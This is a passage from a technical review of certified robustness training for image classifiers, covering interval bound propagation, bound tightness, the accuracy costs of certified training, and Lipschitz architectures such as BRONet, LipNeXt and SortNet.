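Looser bounds never make more networks certifiable. CROWN isn't strictly tighter than IBP, so the theorem about perfect training doesn't apply directly to that pair. But a verifier can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one each time, and this combination certifies everything that either method certifies alone. The advantage of training with IBP must therefore come from the training itself.

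That leaves three possible causes: optimisation, computing demands and generalisation to new images. Computing demands certainly matter, since CROWN ran out of memory on the CIFAR-10 network in the 2021 comparison and is still too computationally demanding for the seven-layer networks in the table. The theorem guarantees that good weights exist for any given set of images, but the best weights for the training images may generalise less well to others. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need the stronger restraint that loose bounds impose. The experiment with widened intervals counts against a general benefit from looseness, because extra looseness only made results worse at radius 0.3.

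There is good evidence that optimisation is the main cause at small radii. There, CROWN overtakes IBP once the loss is smoother or the network is deeper, and CROWN-IBP clearly beats IBP after retuning. CROWN-IBP has a setting for how much weight the tighter bounds keep at the end of training. Kaulen and colleagues found that high values worked best at 2/255, but that values near zero were essential at 8/255. Nobody has yet shown that better optimisation would reverse the preference for IBP at large radii.

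In Melis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, the student classifies 36.69 per cent of images correctly under attack, and the verifier certifies 35.84 per cent. Loose bounds and unfinished searches therefore lower this finished network's certified accuracy by at most 0.85 points. The teacher reaches 41.99 per cent under attack, and its standard accuracy is almost 20 points higher than the student's. Nearly all of the loss of accuracy therefore happens during training, as the network moves towards weights that a verifier can handle.

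The task allows a certified accuracy higher than about 36 per cent, because SortNet, the 1-Lipschitz architecture based on sorting, reaches 40.39 per cent at the same radius. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations on this task. If so, these must come from the networks' size or the limits of their training, since a large enough ReLU network can approximate any robust classifier closely enough for IBP to certify it.

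## What bound-based training does to a network's weights and accuracy

Interval bound propagation (IBP) ignores cancellation, so training with it pushes a network's weights towards having less to cancel. The networks also become less accurate, so the training changes the function they compute as well as how the weights encode it. In principle, it could have changed only the encoding.

### Weights that cancel

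The propagation tightness of Mao and colleagues, the true output width divided by the IBP width, is easiest to calculate for two linear layers, where the true width depends on |W₂W₁| and the IBP width on |W₂| |W₁|. Suppose both layers have the same weights:

W₁ = W₂ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

The first layer turns the inputs x and y into x + y and x − y. The second layer adds and subtracts these, which gives 2x and 2y. In matrix form,

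W₂W₁ = [[2, 0], [0, 2]], |W₂| |W₁| = [[2, 2], [2, 2]].

If each input can move by ε, each output can move by up to 2ε, but IBP gives a bound of 4ε because it doesn't account for y cancelling out of the first output and x out of the second. The tightness is therefore 2/4 = 0.5. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes both widths by the same factor, so scaling the weights down does not make the network tighter.

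IBP is exact on every input box if and only if no entry of W₂W₁ sums both positive and negative terms. Each term is the product of the two weights along one path through a hidden neuron. In the example, one path from y to the first output has product 1 and another has product −1, so the condition fails.

The rule leaves little freedom in the signs of W₂W₁:

1. Take any two inputs, any two outputs and one hidden neuron. Four paths connect the inputs to the outputs through that neuron. Multiplying the four path weights together uses each of the neuron's four weights twice, so the result is a square. It is positive if none of the weights is zero.
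2. If IBP is exact, each path has the same sign as the matching entry of W₂W₁. The four entries therefore also multiply to a positive number.
3. Any three of these signs then determine the fourth. Choosing the signs in the first row and first column fixes all the others.

In a d × d matrix, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10. Every output has to respond to the inputs with the same pattern of signs or its exact opposite. A linear classifier with ten classes would have to split the classes into two groups, and raising any one input would raise all the scores in one group and lower all the scores in the other.

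That is a severe restriction, but it assumes that no weight is zero. For example, a two-layer linear network without zero weights can't compute x + y and x − y with exact IBP bounds, because the signs of the coefficients are +, +, + and −. A network with zero weights can, if its first layer passes x and y on unchanged. But gradient descent rarely makes weights exactly zero, so training a fully connected network is unlikely to produce this solution.

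### How training raises tightness

Mao and colleagues prove that IBP training favours tightness in networks made only of linear layers. Let R(ε) be the average loss computed from IBP boxes of radius ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary loss, and let τ be the tightness. The theorem states that

⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. So, to first order, a gradient-descent step that follows only the extra loss due to the bounds never lowers the tightness. The theorem assumes that:

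- the loss is cross-entropy and no input is larger than 1 in size;
- every pair of an input and an output has the same tightness τ, and no entry of |W₂| |W₁| (or its equivalent for more layers) is zero;
- in relative terms, the entries of the true width matrix respond to changes in the weights at most c times as strongly as those of the IBP width matrix. It is enough that c ≤ 1/(1 + 4M), where M is the largest row sum of the true width matrix. With M = 10, c must be at most about 0.024.

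The theorem depends heavily on the third assumption, that the true width hardly responds to the weights. Under that assumption, shrinking the IBP width, which the training loss rewards, almost has to raise the ratio of true width to IBP width. The current version of the paper includes formal proofs in the proof assistant Lean, so any doubt concerns the assumptions and not the reasoning. The theorem also leaves out the ordinary loss R(0), which could lower the ratio, and it doesn't cover ReLU.

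For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measure tightness locally by removing the neurons that are off at a given image and applying the linear formulas to the rest. This is exact for tiny boxes and stays accurate for larger ones because only about 1 per cent of neurons are unstable at the usual radii. They checked it against an exact solver on small networks trained for MNIST at radius 0.05. The average error was at most 0.5 per cent at radii up to 0.05 and 2.2 per cent at 0.1.

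On a three-layer network for CIFAR-10, tightness under IBP rose with the training radius to 0.98, while adversarial training barely affected it. Another comparison covered five training methods on one four-layer network. COLT combines adversarial training with zonotope bounds and uses no IBP, IBP-R adds a weak IBP penalty to adversarial training, and SABR applies IBP to a small box inside the input set. The table gives tightness, then standard and certified accuracy, both in per cent.

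| Training | 2/255: tightness | 2/255: accuracy | 8/255: tightness | 8/255: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2 / – | 0.007 | 69.3 / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 / 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 / 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0 |

(The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.)

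At each radius, tighter networks have lower standard accuracy, but the loss isn't proportional to the gain in tightness. At 8/255, COLT has a tightness of 0.057 and is 17.6 points less accurate than the adversarially trained network. SABR is about 17 times as tight as COLT but only 3.5 points less accurate. IBP is barely tighter than SABR but loses another six points. The experimenters didn't set tightness directly; it resulted from training, so the table doesn't establish that tightness causes the whole loss.

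The table shows that certification at a small radius doesn't need tight IBP bounds. At 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy with a tightness of 0.033. Mao and colleagues found the same when they varied the size of SABR's box on a seven-layer network. As the box shrank from the full input set, tightness fell sharply and both standard and certified accuracy improved, until the box reached 0.4 times the full radius and tightness fell below 0.5. Tightness depended much more on the size of the box that IBP propagated than on the perturbation radius.

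*CTBENCH* extends this to six certified training methods. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ranking by certified accuracy is the exact reverse of the ranking by tightness, and the best networks have a tightness near 0. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, IBP alone certifies 0.62 per cent of test images, whereas a branch-and-bound verifier certifies 64.41 per cent. The pattern does not hold at the large radii, where the trained networks are much tighter and networks with similar tightness can differ widely in certified accuracy.

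### Lost accuracy and lost robustness

If training on bounds changed only the encoding, it would not affect standard accuracy (accuracy on ordinary images) or accuracy under attack. *CTBENCH* measured both for the same seven-layer architecture, and the table gives the results in per cent. EDAC is a more recent form of adversarial training.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
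|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
| Adversarial | 88.67 / 72.41 | 78.71 / 35.93 | 46.78 / 33.16 |
| Adversarial (EDAC) | 89.18 / 72.42 | 78.95 / 42.48 | 46.79 / 33.16 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 67.69 | 54.28 / 36.02 | 35.97 / 28.49 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 56.10 | 48.51 / 35.48 | 26.77 / 19.84 |

At 2/255, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by two to three points, and MTL-IBP lowers it by about ten more. At 8/255, adversarial training lowers it by about 12 points and MTL-IBP by about 25 more. Replacing EDAC with MTL-IBP also lowers accuracy under attack, by about five points at 2/255 and six at 8/255. Attacks don't use bounds, so this drop means the network itself is less robust, unless the attacks miss more weaknesses in the adversarially trained networks.

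De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found larger gaps with older methods. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the best relaxation they tried had standard error up to 25 points higher than adversarially trained networks, and error under attack up to 15 points higher. On Tiny ImageNet, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. The exception was MNIST with changes measured in the maximum norm, where networks trained with the best relaxation resisted attacks better than adversarially trained ones.

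One proposed explanation is that the task limits accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) puts the best accuracy of certified training on CIFAR-10 at typically half that of standard training. That figure roughly fits the results at 8/255 but not those at 2/255. A Bayes error is one that no classifier can avoid, because the same input could belong to more than one class. Such errors would limit every robust classifier, however it was trained, so they can't explain why training on bounds does worse than training on attacks, except to the extent that the adversarially trained networks are less robust than they look.

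Tighter bounds don't always reduce accuracy, either. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) added a penalty for loose bounds to a certified training method based on a linear relaxation. Certified error fell in every case. On a small MNIST network, it fell in relative terms by 18 per cent at radius 0.1 and by 3.4 per cent at 0.3. Standard error and error under attack also fell in most cases. These gains depend on the starting point, because a network trained on loose bounds has already lost some accuracy because of them, and tightening them can recover part of that loss.

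### Neurons that stay off

IBP also affects which neurons a network uses. For an incoming interval [l, u], the output interval is u − l wide if the neuron is always on, u if it is unstable and 0 if it is always off. The easiest way to narrow the bounds is therefore to push neurons down until they never switch on. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, observed this in IBP training and found it worse when the training radius grew quickly. A neuron that stays off for every image contributes nothing to the network's output, and no gradient passes through it to switch it back on.

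Shi and colleagues used batch normalisation, a standard step that shifts and rescales each neuron's incoming values using their average and spread over a group of training images. This moves the centre of the bounds back towards zero, so fewer neurons end up permanently off. They also used better starting weights and a penalty that balances the neurons' states. With these changes, they needed only 160 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, where an earlier method had used 2,000.

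The measurements in *CTBENCH* don't support treating inactive neurons as a sign that a network computes a simpler function. With ordinary training, an unaltered image activates 43 per cent of the neurons on MNIST and 36 per cent on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.1 on MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP but had higher standard and certified accuracy. At radius 0.3, these two methods kept more neurons active, while IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods did so at the larger radius. The count describes how a network encodes each image, and different images can use different neurons, so a network with few active neurons per image can still compute a complicated function.

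### Fewer bends near each image

Unstable neurons divide the input set around an image into pieces, each with its own linear function, and *CTBENCH* calls this fragmentation. The paper estimated the share of unstable neurons by randomly altering each image 50 times and counting the neurons that switched. Adversarial training reduced this share compared with ordinary training, and certified training reduced it further. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the share under IBP was about a third of that under EDAC.

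On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, sampling found that between 0.97 per cent (IBP) and 1.53 per cent (MTL-IBP) of neurons were unstable. Sampling can miss unstable neurons, but IBP bounds give upper limits of 1.26 and 3.42 per cent for the same two networks, so the true shares must be small.

Of these measurements, this one comes closest to showing a simpler function, because a network with few switching neurons is nearly linear around each image. But neurons can switch without bending the function. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, which is linear, even though both of its neurons switch at zero. The measurement also doesn't show how complicated the function is outside small neighbourhoods of the test images. And adversarial training reduces fragmentation too, so some of the effect comes from robustness rather than the bounds.

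De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested more directly whether bound-based training does the most harm when decision boundaries are complicated. They trained small networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from, some using attacks and others using zonotope bounds. As the spheres moved closer together, the networks trained on bounds fell further behind, with error rates up to 30 percentage points higher on unaltered inputs and 35 higher under attack. The gap in error also widened as the radius of allowed changes grew, and as those changes included more directions, which makes it more likely that one of them leads to the other class.

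In each case, the number of unstable neurons during training also rose. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that when the gap between classes is narrow, the boundary has to follow the data more closely. That would take more linear pieces and so more unstable neurons, which would loosen the bounds. The evidence for the last step is only a correlation because, as they point out, nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed. But the experiment does vary the task, and its results suggest that training on bounds handicaps functions that need many bends within the radius.

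Work on a different problem shows that the number of unstable neurons can also depend on how a network encodes a function. Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate a known function, then use a solver to find the input that gives the best output. The solver has to consider two cases for every unstable neuron. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, added penalties for unstable neurons, wide IBP bounds and loose relaxations to the training loss. The solver then ran up to 10,000 times faster, and the networks still imitated their targets with competitive accuracy. Each target function stayed the same, so most of the speedup must have come from encoding it better. But some of the targets had only two inputs, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers, which have thousands.

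No one appears to have made a measurement that would settle the matter for image classifiers. One could count the linear pieces along long paths between images, or find the smallest network that reproduces a certified network's outputs, and then do the same for an adversarially trained network of equal accuracy and compare the two.

### Blur, noise and brightness

*CTBENCH* compared networks on images altered in ways that training never covered. It used MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to handwritten digits, and a similar collection for CIFAR-10. Networks with certified training did better than ordinary ones on images with local damage such as blur, noise and pixelation. They did worse when brightness or contrast changed, which alters the whole image by more than the certified radius. Adversarial training produced a different pattern. For example, networks with certified training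 did particularly well on digits reduced to their outlines, while adversarially trained ones did better on digits with a stripe across them.

The two kinds of training therefore produce functions that rely on different features, and these tests don't rank them by simplicity. *CTBENCH* also divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones, so a network can score higher while classifying fewer corrupted images correctly. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network classifies 54.28 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 91.27 per cent for ordinary training. Even if a corruption didn't reduce the certified network's accuracy, the ordinary network would match it by keeping about 60 per cent of its clean accuracy.

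### Images and classes that lose most

Certified networks tend to fail on the same images. *CTBENCH* tested six networks, each trained with a different certified method, on 10,000 test images. It counted the images that a verifier could certify for none of the networks and those it could certify for all six. The expected numbers are for networks that fail independently.

| Setting | None of six: observed | None: expected | All six: observed | All: expected |
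|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

Networks with different architectures also fail certification on many of the same images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a five-layer and a seven-layer network, both trained with IBP, had 526 uncertified images in common, compared with the 48 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the verifier makes little difference, since two branch-and-bound verifiers disagreed on only 15 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255.

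*CTBENCH* suggests that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty. Some surely do, because the uncertified images include those that the networks misclassify even when unaltered, which at 8/255 is about half of all images. But all six methods rely on IBP, so the networks might also share failures that IBP causes. *CTBENCH* doesn't report which of the uncertified images an adversarially trained network classifies correctly under attack. That comparison would help separate the two explanations.

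Most of the evidence about whole classes concerns adversarial training. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that it raises standard error much more for cats and dogs, which ordinary networks already misclassify most often, than for cars and ships. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) attributes such gaps at least partly to classes having similar features. Giving the weaker classes more weight in training narrowed the gaps but lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

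*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness, using a score based on how confidently a network prefers the correct class. Cats were the weakest class in 76 per cent of the networks, and cars were most often the strongest. Networks that were more robust overall tended to have larger gaps between classes. Shah and colleagues note that researchers could also total existing certificates by class, but say nobody had yet done so with measures of inequality.

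The closest example in bound-based training is *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which trained networks to be certifiable only against chosen mistakes. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one version protected against confusing animals with vehicles but not one animal with another. It left far fewer of the chosen mistakes possible, and had higher standard accuracy, than a network trained to resist every confusion equally. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) later did something similar with certificates that hold with high probability, obtained by adding random noise to the input. It describes the 2018 paper as the only known earlier work that both trained and certified networks this way.

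So certified training loses part of its accuracy by protecting fine distinctions, such as cat against dog. The sphere experiment supports this, since the classes closest together lost the most accuracy. If this holds for bounds in general, requiring certificates would favour models that make coarse distinctions over models that make fine ones. Testing this would require comparing networks trained on attacks with networks trained on bounds, class by class, and no such comparison seems to exist.

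## Which architectures earn the best certificates

Developers choose a network's layers before certified training adjusts its weights. If they have to produce certificates, they will tend to keep designs that certify well and drop others, including some that would have performed better. Which designs they keep depends on the certification method. Interval bound propagation (IBP) favours wide, fairly shallow networks, while Lipschitz certificates favour layers that preserve distances, which developers can stack much deeper.

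### Width and depth under IBP

Consider two linear layers with d neurons between them. Each entry of W₂W₁ adds up d products, one for each path through a hidden neuron. Before training the weights are random, so about half of the products are negative and most of the sum cancels. Its typical size grows like √d. IBP removes the minus signs before adding, so its sum grows like d. Mao and colleagues calculate the resulting propagation tightness (the true output width divided by the IBP width) for normally distributed weights:

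τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With 500 hidden neurons τ is 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide.

Depth loosens the bounds far more than width does. With L layers, tightness is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋. For six layers of width 500, that is 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so the IBP box is more than 5,000 times too wide.

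Mao and colleagues used IBP bounds to train convolutional networks of 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, then measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell, although extra depth normally lets a network fit its data better. Tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and rose again beyond that. This suggests that training had to push the deeper networks harder towards weights that give tight bounds, which left them less freedom to fit the images. Deep networks without shortcut connections can also be hard to train for reasons unrelated to bounds, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

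By contrast, the certified share kept rising as the seven-layer network grew from half its usual width to 16 times that width, though by less each time. The table shows how doubling the width affected standard and certified accuracy (both in per cent) on test images.

| Setting | Training | Usual width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93 / 55.85 | 68.06 / 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43 / 60.87 | 80.46 / 62.03 |
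| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 79.89 / 63.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35 / 34.17 | 47.83 / 33.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78 / 34.12 | 51.56 / 34.95 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33 / 19.46 | 25.40 / 19.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63 / 21.21 | 28.97 / 21.36 |

Certified accuracy rose in six of the seven comparisons. In four of those six, the gain was under half a point, about as much as repeated runs of the same training can differ, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single comparison.

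### Why boxes need more room than points

Width helps even though wider layers are less tight when their weights are randomly initialized. Mao and colleagues explain this with a theorem about squeezing data through a narrow layer.

Suppose each data point consists of d numbers, but the data vary in only k independent directions. A linear network can compress each point to k numbers and rebuild it exactly. But a box around a point extends in all d directions, including those in which the data never vary. Each hidden neuron combines many inputs and accumulates some of the uncertainty in each, and each output then combines k hidden neurons.

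If the k directions are random and d is much larger than k, the best possible output box is on average about √(2k/π) times as wide as the input box, and the IBP box is about 2k/π times as wide. For k = 100, these factors are about 8 and 64. A hidden layer with d neurons avoids this widening because it can pass each number on unchanged.

A layer can be wide enough to carry all the information in an image but too narrow to keep the box tight. The theorem is about reconstructing the input, which a classifier doesn't need to do, so it makes the benefit of width plausible but doesn't establish how wide a classifier should be.

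### Layers that preserve length

The Lipschitz designs in this line of work measure changes by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Their radii are therefore not comparable with those in the table above. A common radius is 36/255. In a CIFAR-10 image, this allows a change of up to 36/255 if only one pixel value changes, but only 0.65/255 per value if all 3,072 change equally.

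A layer-by-layer bound is useful only if the layers don't shrink the differences the network needs. Orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, preserve the length of every vector, so each has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, as does any product of them. Together with an activation that preserves the gradient norm, they let a network get deeper without loosening its certificate.

The difficulty is keeping the weights orthogonal while gradient descent changes them. Two early designs start from an unrestricted matrix θ and form A = θ − θᵀ, which changes sign when its rows and columns swap places. The Cayley layer then uses

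W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

and SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) uses the exponential series

W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Cayley and SOC layers are both exactly orthogonal in principle. With A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], Cayley gives a quarter turn and SOC a turn of one radian. But SOC relies on an infinite series, which a computer has to cut short. Stopping at A²/2 in this example would lengthen every vector by 12 per cent, and certificates that assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 would give too large a radius. SOC uses more terms than that, but *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang et al., 2025) still lists the truncation as a possible source of invalid certificates.

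AOL, from Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, only guarantees a constant of at most 1. It divides column j of θ by

√(Σₖ |θᵀθ|ⱼₖ).

For a matrix with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the divisors are √2 and √3. The resulting matrix has a constant of exactly 1, but it shrinks some vectors to 41 per cent of their length. If the columns are perpendicular, the same rule makes the matrix orthogonal. Prach and Lampert found that training makes the weights nearly orthogonal even though nothing requires it, which is fairly direct evidence that the certificate itself favours orthogonal weights.

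*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) introduced SLL, a residual layer that builds in the activation:

x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b),

where D is a diagonal matrix that limits the layer's constant to 1. With one neuron, θ = D = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. An ordinary stack of ReLU layers with a constant of 1 can't do this.

LiResNet estimates each block's Lipschitz constant during training and adds the product of the estimates to the loss as a penalty, without imposing an exact constraint. BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, returns to exact orthogonality and computes W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ without a series expansion. This matrix reverses the directions spanned by V's columns and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged.

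The table gives published CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, for models trained without extra images. The last two rows are versions of LipNeXt, a 2026 design.

| Design | Parameters (millions) | Standard | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 |
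| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |

Most of the improvement in these numbers came from sources other than layer design. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same LiResNet backbone, with the same loss and the same extra images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4 to 78.3 per cent. The worst of the seven came within two points of the best, even though memory limits restricted it to two backbone layers instead of twelve.

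On ImageNet, improvements to LiResNet raised its certified accuracy from 35.3 to 37.6 per cent. A better loss accounted for 1.3 points of this, a length-preserving pooling step for 0.5 and a new layer for another 0.5. The loss gives less weight to images that already have large margins, so more of the network's limited capacity goes to the others. Adding four million generated images to CIFAR-10 made a bigger difference than any of these, raising LiResNet's certified accuracy from 69.8 to 78.1 per cent.

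### LipNeXt: shifts and absolute values

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, was designed to make orthogonal layers computationally practical in very large networks. It stores orthogonal matrices directly and updates each one by a small rotation, W ← W exp(Δ). Large networks train in small steps, so Δ is tiny and the first three terms of the exponential series, I + Δ + Δ²/2, are often enough. For a rotation by 0.01 radians, stopping there changes lengths by about one part in a billion. These errors add up, so once per pass through the data the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

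The network also has to move information between pixels. Modern image networks often do this with depthwise convolutions, which apply a separate small filter to each channel (one layer of numbers across the image). Hu and colleagues prove that, when the image wraps around at its edges, such a filter preserves length only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. A filter like that can only shift the channel and possibly flip its sign.

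The reason is easiest to see in one dimension:

1. A linear step that preserves all lengths also preserves right angles. Two images with one bright pixel each, in different places, are perpendicular.
2. Filtering turns each bright pixel into a copy of the filter. Let a and b be the filter's first and last nonzero weights, s pixels apart.
3. If the bright pixels are also s apart, the two copies overlap at exactly one pixel, where one has the value a and the other b. Their inner product is ab, which isn't zero, so the right angle is gone.

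This argument works only if the image is more than twice as wide as the filter. Otherwise, the copies could overlap a second time where the edges meet. Hu and colleagues don't state this condition, and the theorem is false without it. For example, the weights ½, ½, ½ and −½ preserve length on a ring of four pixels. Small filters on ordinary images easily satisfy the condition.

The theorem also covers only filters that treat each channel separately. BRONet's convolutions mix channels, so overlaps in one channel can cancel those in another, which lets them be orthogonal without being shifts. Certification therefore doesn't always require shifts, which LipNeXt uses to save computation.

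A LipNeXt block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions) and undoes the multiplication. A second orthogonal matrix then mixes the channels again. Without the shifts, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent. Shifting every channel also lowers accuracy, to 79.0 per cent, perhaps because the network loses information about position.

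The activation replaces three quarters of the values with their absolute values and leaves the rest unchanged. It can do the same job as MaxMin, the activation that sorts pairs of numbers. Rotating a pair (a, b) gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives

(a + b + |a − b|)/2 and (a + b − |a − b|)/2,

which are the larger and smaller of a and b. Replacing LipNeXt's activation with MaxMin lowered standard accuracy by only 0.6 points.

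LipNeXt has no attention layers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Two billion parameters on ImageNet

The table compares LipNeXt with its predecessors on ImageNet. Each cell gives standard and certified accuracy in per cent, and the results at the two radii come from separately trained networks.

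| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt has more than double LiResNet's standard accuracy, and its certified accuracy is eight points higher. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt with two billion parameters leads by only half a point of certified accuracy over a BRONet with 86 million parameters trained on two million extra images.

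The best ordinary classifiers exceed 90 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, usually after training on far more images. The largest LipNeXt is more than 30 points behind in standard accuracy, even at the smaller radius.

Hu and colleagues also varied width and depth on 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1. At a depth of 32 blocks, each increase in width in the next table doubles the number of parameters.

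| Width | Standard (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |

Certified accuracy rises by nearly two points with each doubling of width and shows no sign of levelling off. Depth helps less. At width 2,048, going from 32 to 64 blocks added 0.7 points, and going to 128 added nothing. With a total of one billion parameters, 32 blocks did best, but certified accuracy varied by only 1.4 points across networks with 8 to 128 blocks. So depth doesn't hurt Lipschitz certificates the way it seems to hurt IBP, presumably because adding orthogonal layers doesn't loosen the bound.

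Low-precision arithmetic in large-scale training can also undermine certificates. LipNeXt trains in a number format with only two or three significant digits, but its certificates assume a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Brau and colleagues point out that the constant's validity therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. Developers could measure the finished matrices in high precision, but that wouldn't cover rounding when the network runs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that a program using exact arithmetic still issued false certificates because the networks it certified rounded their calculations. Someone who controls the weights can cause false certificates even for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray also gives a fast method that accounts for the rounding, and tested it on fully connected networks.

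### Distance neurons for the maximum norm

Orthogonal layers suit Euclidean distance. For the maximum norm, where every pixel may change by up to ε, *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) proposed a different basic neuron:

y = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

If each input moves by at most δ, each difference changes by at most δ, and so does the largest difference. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1 for any weights, so training needs no constraint on them. Zhang and colleagues later suggested that the design succeeds because it can compute maxima. It can therefore handle functions such as OR, for which networks with norm-limited affine layers and activations that act on one neuron at a time get only tiny certified radii.

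A SortNet neuron uses more than the largest value. It adds constants to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them and forms a weighted sum, with weights whose sizes total at most 1. Sorting thousands of numbers for every neuron would be slow, so the practical version gives the i-th largest value the weight (1 − ρ)ρⁱ⁻¹, for some ρ between 0 and 1. With these weights, training can avoid sorting. Each neuron instead drops each value with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest, which on average equals the weighted sum. For example, with the values 3 and 1 and ρ = 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. Random dropping gives 3 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is also 1.75.

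The next table compares the standard and certified accuracy, in per cent, of SortNet and AD-CERT. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains ReLU networks by combining IBP with distillation.

| Setting | SortNet | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

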